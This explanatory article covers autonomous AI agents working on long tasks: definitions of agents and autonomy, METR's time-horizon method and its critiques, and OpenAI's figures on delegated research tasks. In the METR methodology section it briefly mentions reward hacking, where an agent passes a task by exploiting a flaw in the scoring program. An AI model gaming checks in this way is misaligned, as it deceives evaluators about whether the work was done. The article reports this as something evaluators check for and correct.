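# Autonomous AI agents that work for long periods: why they are spreading and what they imply for AI risk

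## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what counts as a long task?

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools, with little or no human help. Each agent is built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies use these agents mostly to write and repair software, and increasingly for research, data analysis and office work.

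Developers make a large language model by training a program on huge quantities of text until it can predict the next token (a fragment of text) well. Further training teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and write computer code, but it still produces only text, which by itself changes nothing outside the conversation. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model chooses again.

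Researchers have not agreed on that definition or any other. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the term in computer science to the 1970s and find that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model directing its own process and use of tools. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent more broadly, as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. The loop is a narrower test and easier to apply to a given piece of software.

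### Once round the loop

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents the loop with a small repair job. A programmer gives the agent its goal in one sentence, asking it to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) The model first outputs a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. This one requests a run of the tests. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, which shows that three tests fail. The model next requests the contents of the faulty file and the test file, and the software returns them. The model then requests an edit and another run, and this time all three tests pass. On the fourth pass, the model writes a one-line report, and the loop ends because the output contains no tool call.

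The scaffold, which OpenAI's engineers call a harness, is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and it runs the loop. Of these, memory matters most for long jobs. In OpenAI's coding agent, each new request to the model contains the whole conversation so far, so the input grows with every tool result (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. When a job nears this limit, the scaffold replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns developers that instructions from early in the job may be lost.

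The number of passes through the loop varies by job. Anthropic says that answering a question about which files a folder holds takes two or three, while reorganising a module and its tests takes dozens of tool calls. Bolin says a job can take hundreds. The two sources also use the word "turn" differently. Anthropic's documentation uses it for a single pass through the loop, while Bolin uses it for everything that happens between a person's message and the agent's final reply, which is the sense relevant to autonomy.

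### Autonomy is separate from capability

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent chooses and carries out its actions without a person deciding or approving them. Much of it depends on settings in the scaffold. In Anthropic's software, a developer can let some tools run automatically, block others, and require a person's approval for the rest. The developer can also cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools, which can take a long time when the instruction is as open-ended as "improve this codebase".

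The same model can therefore be closely supervised in one deployment and unsupervised in another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. On this view, an agent that scores well on tests has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a riskier combination, in which agents sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence.

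Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate every level with the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and they keep the model and its tools constant.

| Level | Role of the user | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises pages on demand |
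| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for direction and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only at obstacles it cannot resolve, such as a login page, or for actions that need sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

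In this scheme the "user" may be another AI agent. That is convenient for engineers who build systems out of many agents, but it means that an agent can be rated at a low level of autonomy even when no person is involved. The important question for risk is whether a human makes or approves the decisions.

Other scales mix autonomy with ability. The scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) runs from a system that can conduct one automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight, so ability and autonomy rise together. The paper also notes that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. *Agents of Chaos* uses a six-level scale on which an agent moves up by recognising when a task is beyond its ability and calling in a person, which depends on the agent's skill rather than on how people configure it. *Separating Capability from Permission*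 (2026) rates capability and permitted autonomy separately. The capability rating helps an organisation decide how much autonomy to allow but does not determine the answer.

Feng and colleagues do not fully separate autonomy and capability either. They propose measuring an agent's autonomy by the least user involvement it needs to pass a set of tasks, and a more capable agent will need less. An agent's level of autonomy also does not measure how dangerous it is. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people cede more control as autonomy rises, which is true almost by definition. But Feng and colleagues point out that an agent able to earn money after one click of approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no click.

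Autonomy matters in practice because people delegate to agents, handing over a whole piece of work instead of asking for an answer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that people mostly told Codex, OpenAI's agent, to do things (debug this, draft that), while chatbot users much more often ask for information or advice. People mainly hand over the execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made roughly 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each message from a person set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

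### Three clocks

Public debate about "how long agents can work" runs together three quantities, all of which come in hours.

The most quoted measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert takes. METR states explicitly that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write code in one go where a person would try, look things up and try again.

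METR also counts a task as long only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Running time is how long an agent works by the clock. The unsupervised interval is the time, or the number of actions, between consecutive human checks on the agent.

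Suppose an online shop wants to move its payment code to a new provider, a job that would take an experienced engineer eight hours. An agent starts at 10:00. At 10:20 it stops to ask which currencies the shop accepts, and the engineer answers. At 10:45 the engineer notices that the agent has misunderstood how refunds work and corrects it. At 11:00 the agent finishes and the tests pass. The task was eight hours long in human time, the running time was one hour, and the longest unsupervised interval was 25 minutes. This single run can't establish the agent's time horizon, which depends on success rates over many tasks. METR's tests also involve no human help, so a run that needed two interventions would not show that the agent could do the job alone.

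Measured figures can differ by more than those in this invented case. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model that winter, at nearly five hours. The results are compatible because Anthropic's figures describe everyday use, while METR's describes the difficulty of test problems. Even Anthropic's figures only approximate the unsupervised interval, because some users approve every action during a stretch, possibly without reading, while others have left the room.

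Journalists sometimes confuse the time a person would need for a task with the time an agent spends on it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the tasks its researchers gave to agents by the time a person would need, and found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had involved at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding about tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", mistaking a measure of difficulty for a measure of how long agents worked. The need for supervision can also change while task length stays the same. OpenAI's later estimates, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), show that agents completed 35% of tasks in that same band without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March.

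Total hours of agent work also don't show how long any one agent worked. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, with each employee running several agents at once.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting a human proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check line by line. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that the model ran for 11 days, with limited human guidance, on work that people had expected to take years. The mathematician behind the Xena blog, who had been formalizing a more modern proof, conceded the race in *FLT* (2026). By METR's criterion, though, this does not amount to a time horizon of years, because a formalization can be at least partly split into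 lemmas that separate agents can prove in parallel.

### From chatbots to coding agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It answered in text, and the user then did the work. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists and start-ups ran the same kind of model in a loop. The best-known result, Auto-GPT, took a goal in plain language and wrote its own list of steps to reach it. These early agents drew a lot of attention but finished little, because they repeated steps, drifted from the goal and built on their own mistakes.

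Two years later, companies were selling agents as products. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released a first, limited version of Codex in April. Programming was a natural place to start because, as Johnston and colleagues note, software is comparatively easy to verify. A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check automatically, and the standard example is writing code that must pass tests.

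Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates wider use to the beginning of 2026, when ordinary users began letting Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, work freely on their desktops, calendars and files. Many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 worked in a single conversation, but by February 2026 Anthropic was describing systems of several agents that ran on their own for hours. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

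Two claims about this development need separate tests. The first is that agents can do increasingly long pieces of work with little supervision, and that people delegate the work because they benefit from doing so. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) makes a version of this claim, describing knowledge work as moving from single interactions to long delegated tasks, though OpenAI sells agents and so has an interest in saying this. The second claim is that autonomy makes ecological competition possible, meaning that systems acting for themselves compete for limited resources, and the outcome determines which of them persist and multiply. An agent that acts unsupervised for long periods might take part in such competition if further conditions hold, whereas a chatbot that waits for each question does not. Usage data can settle much of the first claim but not the second, because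 an agent may work alone for days while people still decide whether it exists and whether it is copied.

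## How long are the tasks that AI agents can finish?

The best-known evidence that agents can do longer tasks is METR's series of time horizons. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. By November 2026, the strongest public models had a horizon of about a working week. These figures mainly describe software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They are points on a fitted curve, so their meaning depends on how METR builds that curve.

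### How METR calculates a time horizon

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of test questions a system answers correctly, but it is hard to tell from that percentage what the system could do at work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed instead measuring a system's capability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete.

The method needs tasks of many different lengths. Most of the figures below are based on a suite of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest up to 30 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar problems,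 and METR gives less weight to each task in a large family so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate the results.

METR measures how long each task takes a person by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and around four people usually try each task. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For times of two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

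The agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and tokens. METR checks the runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without really doing the task, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Reviewers re-score the runs where they find it.

METR now has a list of each agent's successes and failures on tasks of known length. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

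log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task, in minutes, and p is the probability that the agent succeeds. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. For each agent, the fit gives α, the natural logarithm of the odds on a one-minute task, and β, the amount by which that logarithm drops each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the logarithm is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

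Suppose the fit gives α = 4.9 and β = 0.7. The 50% horizon is then 2⁷ = 128 minutes, a little over two hours, and the 80% horizon is about 2⁵ = 32 minutes. With a β of 0.7, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
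| 256 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 512 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In this example, the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon. Real agents can have much flatter curves, which makes the difference larger. The first published estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about fourteen to one.

### From two seconds to a working week

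The table shows 50% horizons for a selection of leading models, with 95% confidence intervals for those in the middle of the series.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
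| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | |

METR has revised its estimates for individual models as its methods changed. Its first estimate for GPT-5 was about two and a quarter hours. The *Time Horizon 1.1* suite raised that by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR then found a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. The table's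 figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best agents. When METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the model's result is a lower limit.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information,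 a technology news site, for the main results: recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

To measure how fast the horizon is growing, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the rate of doubling. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. For models released since 2023, *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, and for those released since 2024 it gives 89 days. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, one of 131 days by 6.9, and one of 3.6 months by 10.

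Forecasters who relied on the slower rate underestimated progress. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results five weeks after the forecast, and by early March Cotra, who now works at METR, considered the prediction much too conservative. The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of Cotra's range, although METR measured it on different tasks.

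Whether agents' progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. METR's suite has roughly similar numbers of tasks at each doubling of task length. Agents' raw scores on it have risen at a roughly steady rate, and each steady gain carries an agent past another doubling. Progress therefore looks linear in raw score but exponential in hours of task length. Hours are the better unit if the value or danger of a piece of work grows with the time it would take a person.

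### What a 50% success rate hides

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

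Human time is therefore only a rough guide to which tasks an agent can do. Two tasks may each take an engineer two hours, one because it involves a lot of routine typing and the other because it needs an unusual idea. An agent may do the first easily and be unable to do the second. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If each run succeeded independently with the probability that the fitted curve predicts, all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they did 83% of the time.

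With results like GPT-5's, making six attempts at each task near the horizon would produce a success on at most about two thirds of the tasks, because the agent fails at the remaining third however often it tries. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. A user who learns which tasks the agent always completes can delegate those with far better than even odds of success, including some that are longer than its 50% horizon.

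People who want to leave an agent unsupervised usually need it to succeed much more than 50% of the time, and METR's data are less informative about higher success rates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because an accurate estimate would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar.

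The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit performance on short tasks separately from performance on long ones. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) acknowledges that an agent can end up with a lower 80% horizon after improving on tasks it usually fails. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the agent does those just as well as before. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

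People fail at long tasks too, so a 50% success rate may be an unfairly strict standard for agents on very long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than people, using success curves fitted separately to METR's human attempts and the model's. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

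The comparison is reasonable, but the growth rate is sensitive to small changes in reliability. When two curves fall at similar rates, raising one slightly moves their crossing point a long way. If the model became more reliable than people at every task length, the curves would never cross and the horizon would be infinite. A doubling time of 1.9 months may therefore reflect a fairly modest gain in reliability.

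### How far to trust the numbers

The time horizons of recent models depend on very few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The lengths of the rest were estimates. When an agent solves nearly every task in the suite, it is also hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. This is why the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower end. Cotra wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because levels of ability are so hard to distinguish at that range.

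Earlier models had the same problem. The original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a criticism from December 2025, concluded from this that there was too little data to be reliable. That is a fair objection to ranking two models whose intervals overlap, but a weaker one to the overall trend, because the horizons have grown from seconds to hours, far more than the uncertainty in any single estimate.

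Errors in the human times are harder to see because METR's published intervals treat those times as exact. METR thinks its times are probably too long, since the people it hires know nothing about a project beforehand. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and an engineer familiar with the code might do it faster. But ignoring failed attempts biases the times downward. If two engineers finish a task in five hours and two others give up after ten, averaging only the successful times makes the task look easier than it is.

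*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through to the final results. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

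Errors in METR's human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. If all the human times were double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length affects the trend. If METR timed one-minute tasks correctly but overestimated 17-hour tasks by a factor of two, apparent growth from one minute to 17 hours would be nine doublings instead of ten. A doubling time of four months would then really be about four and a half. The same error would matter more over a shorter period. If it fell entirely within a year that seemed to contain three doublings, that year would really have contained two.

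This makes the long-run trend more trustworthy than the recent acceleration, because METR mostly had to estimate how long its long tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler identifies another possible error of this kind that the public data can't rule out. If METR assigned its most skilled people to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it was.

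### Is a longer task always a harder one?

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's data. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions. In their fuller model the basic equation becomes:

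log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

α now stands for the AI system's ability and θ for the difficulty of the individual task. Difficulty depends partly on how long the task takes a human, but it also varies between families of tasks and between individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a spline to the relation between difficulty and human time. A spline is a curve made of smooth pieces joined together, which can bend to follow the data.

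The spline is close to a straight line for most of the range, as METR's formula assumes, but it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A typical 20-minute task in the suite was barely harder for an AI system than a typical three-minute one. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

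To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to some task families and predicted results on others. Both models predicted better than a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The criticism therefore mostly concerns the history of the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

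They also found that their ability scores, which have no units, match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly once put on the same scale (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's chart may thus be a very good record of general ability at software tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

The flat stretch matters for the future because difficulty may not keep rising steadily as tasks get longer. In October 2026, when the longest tasks in the suite took about 30 hours, Nguyen and Fithian warned that the curve might turn flat or steep beyond that point. METR's November update moved into this range. If 40-hour tasks are mostly 10-hour tasks with more routine work, an agent's horizon could jump from 10 hours to 40 with little gain in ability. If they require a kind of planning that shorter tasks don't, the same jump would mean a large gain.

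Extending the trend line by years is riskier still. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, with no sign of the growth levelling off. But when Moss fitted four reasonable kinds of trend to the later data, all four matched the past about equally well and gave very different forecasts. Even if growth stays exponential, the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, a year of growth would give a little over three working weeks at METR's original seven-month doubling time, and about ten working weeks at 3.6 months.

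### Horizons outside software

A long horizon in programming doesn't imply a long one elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including scientific questions, self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs. Some of the data were much rougher than METR's own, and METR warns readers to treat any single result as noisy. Taken together, the benchmarks showed similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. For example, if an agent had a 40-hour horizon in software and a horizon a hundred times shorter in another field, the shorter one would be 24 minutes.

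A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems, and this may not be true of some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little connection between human time and difficulty for AI when it tested the understanding of videos. A likely explanation is that a person needs two hours to watch a two-hour film, however simple the question about it. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 finding by Mertens and colleagues that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. They suggest that something other than human time may be a better measure of difficulty for robots.

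Even within software and AI research, METR's tasks are tidier than most of what people do at work. According to Newsroom America, the November update found models weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work.

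## How do agents perform on real work?

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI, which tracks what happens when its own researchers hand tasks to coding agents. In a report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October without human intervention, up from 23% in March. (The hours are estimates of how long a person would need.)

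That is fast growth, but both this rate and the 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks are well below what we would expect from METR's results. By METR's formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of a working week should complete roughly 80% to 90% of three-hour tasks. The difference comes partly from how the two organisations measure success and partly from the nature of the work.

### How OpenAI counts a success

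For its September report, which covered January to July, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges how other agents' tasks turned out. The results include only tasks with a "ground truth outcome", meaning there was some way to tell whether the work had succeeded, and exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI also left out any point on its success chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November figures come from an updated method, so they don't continue the September series.

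The exclusions could change the results a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and the classifier can judge only 80 of them and counts 37 as successes. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 37% to 57%, depending on the other 20. The uncertain cases probably include much of the work that is hardest to check, such as an analysis whose conclusion nobody has yet tested. If agents do worse on that work, the reported rate is too high. The 50-session rule probably removes mostly very long tasks, because people delegate fewer of them.

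"Without intervention" is a stricter standard than "successful", since many of the successes in the September data needed a person's help. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at complex inference coding tasks without intervention 25% of the time. The other 75% includes work that an agent finished after some help, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is wrong to describe agents as failing 75% of these tasks. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed alone, since a researcher may step in out of impatience or because the plan has changed.

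Success varied widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The rate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. One plausible reason is that monitoring means looking for signs of trouble that engineers already know about, while inference code has to be fast as well as correct and fit into a large existing system. These two rates are more useful than the overall average to a manager deciding whether to leave an agent alone.

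The success rates hardly cover decisions about what to research. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex had helped to generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

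OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks agents do well and handed over more of those, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. The figures are therefore good evidence of how often delegation works at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of how much the agents have improved.

### From success rates to horizons

METR's logistic formula can turn OpenAI's two bands into rough time horizons. The middles of the bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart, so the drop in the log odds of success from the first band to the second gives β, the slope of the curve. The time horizons can then be calculated from β and the success rate in either band.

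| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Two points are too few to test the curve drawn through them, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. Still, in the last two rows, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This happened because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve, a weakness of 80% horizons that METR acknowledges. Agents may have become much more reliable on 15-minute tasks without this calculation showing it. Judging progress on real work by an 80% horizon therefore requires data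 from short tasks as well.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate by a factor of 33?

Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compares the 80% horizons that agents achieved inside OpenAI and Google with the ones METR's chart would predict for the same models. The predicted horizon was 33 times the achieved one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. OpenAI's figures are from its November data, and Google's comparable figures are from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document in which Google describes the model and its test results.

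Naam also compares the companies' data with the 80% horizon predicted for the best models available on 1 September 2026, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 177 times the one in Google's, so the horizons on real work were about 12 minutes and nine minutes. The 12-minute figure is close to the 16 minutes that the rough calculation above gives for October. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, is about as inaccurate, with horizons 111 and 114 times too long. Naam says the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

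Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. This favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones that people face at work, even in programming. Naam acknowledges that METR understands this problem and has been trying to fix it.

One objection to the predictions is that the 26.7-hour horizon is an estimate, not a METR measurement. Naam's figures convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR horizon. This extrapolates to a length at which METR's own tasks had become unreliable even for measuring 50% horizons. If the conversion overestimates the horizon, the gap looks larger than it is.

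Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for a comparison at 80%. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another company's software, or to get a result from data that don't contain it. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a β of 0.7, it can do that only at a quarter of the task length of its ordinary 80% horizon, whereas its 50% horizon shrinks by just 30%. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore account for a fourfold gap at 80%, even if the agent is no worse at the possible ones. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but ErnestScribbler notes that METR's suite includes some that none of its human testers completed.

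A third objection is that people delegate harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the improvement. People do delegate longer work. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. But OpenAI compares tasks of similar length, so longer tasks can't explain a low success rate within a length band. The objection holds only if three-hour tasks were harder in October than in March. They may have been, since people tend to start with tasks they expect to work. But researchers may also have learned to avoid the three-hour tasks that agents do badly, in which case OpenAI's figures overstate progress.

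Some critics suggest instead that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies Naam studied. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data and criticises the company for not publishing figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "led", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI points out that this is a different measure from OpenAI's. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can show that the division of labour at Anthropic is changing, but it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because it doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds unaided.

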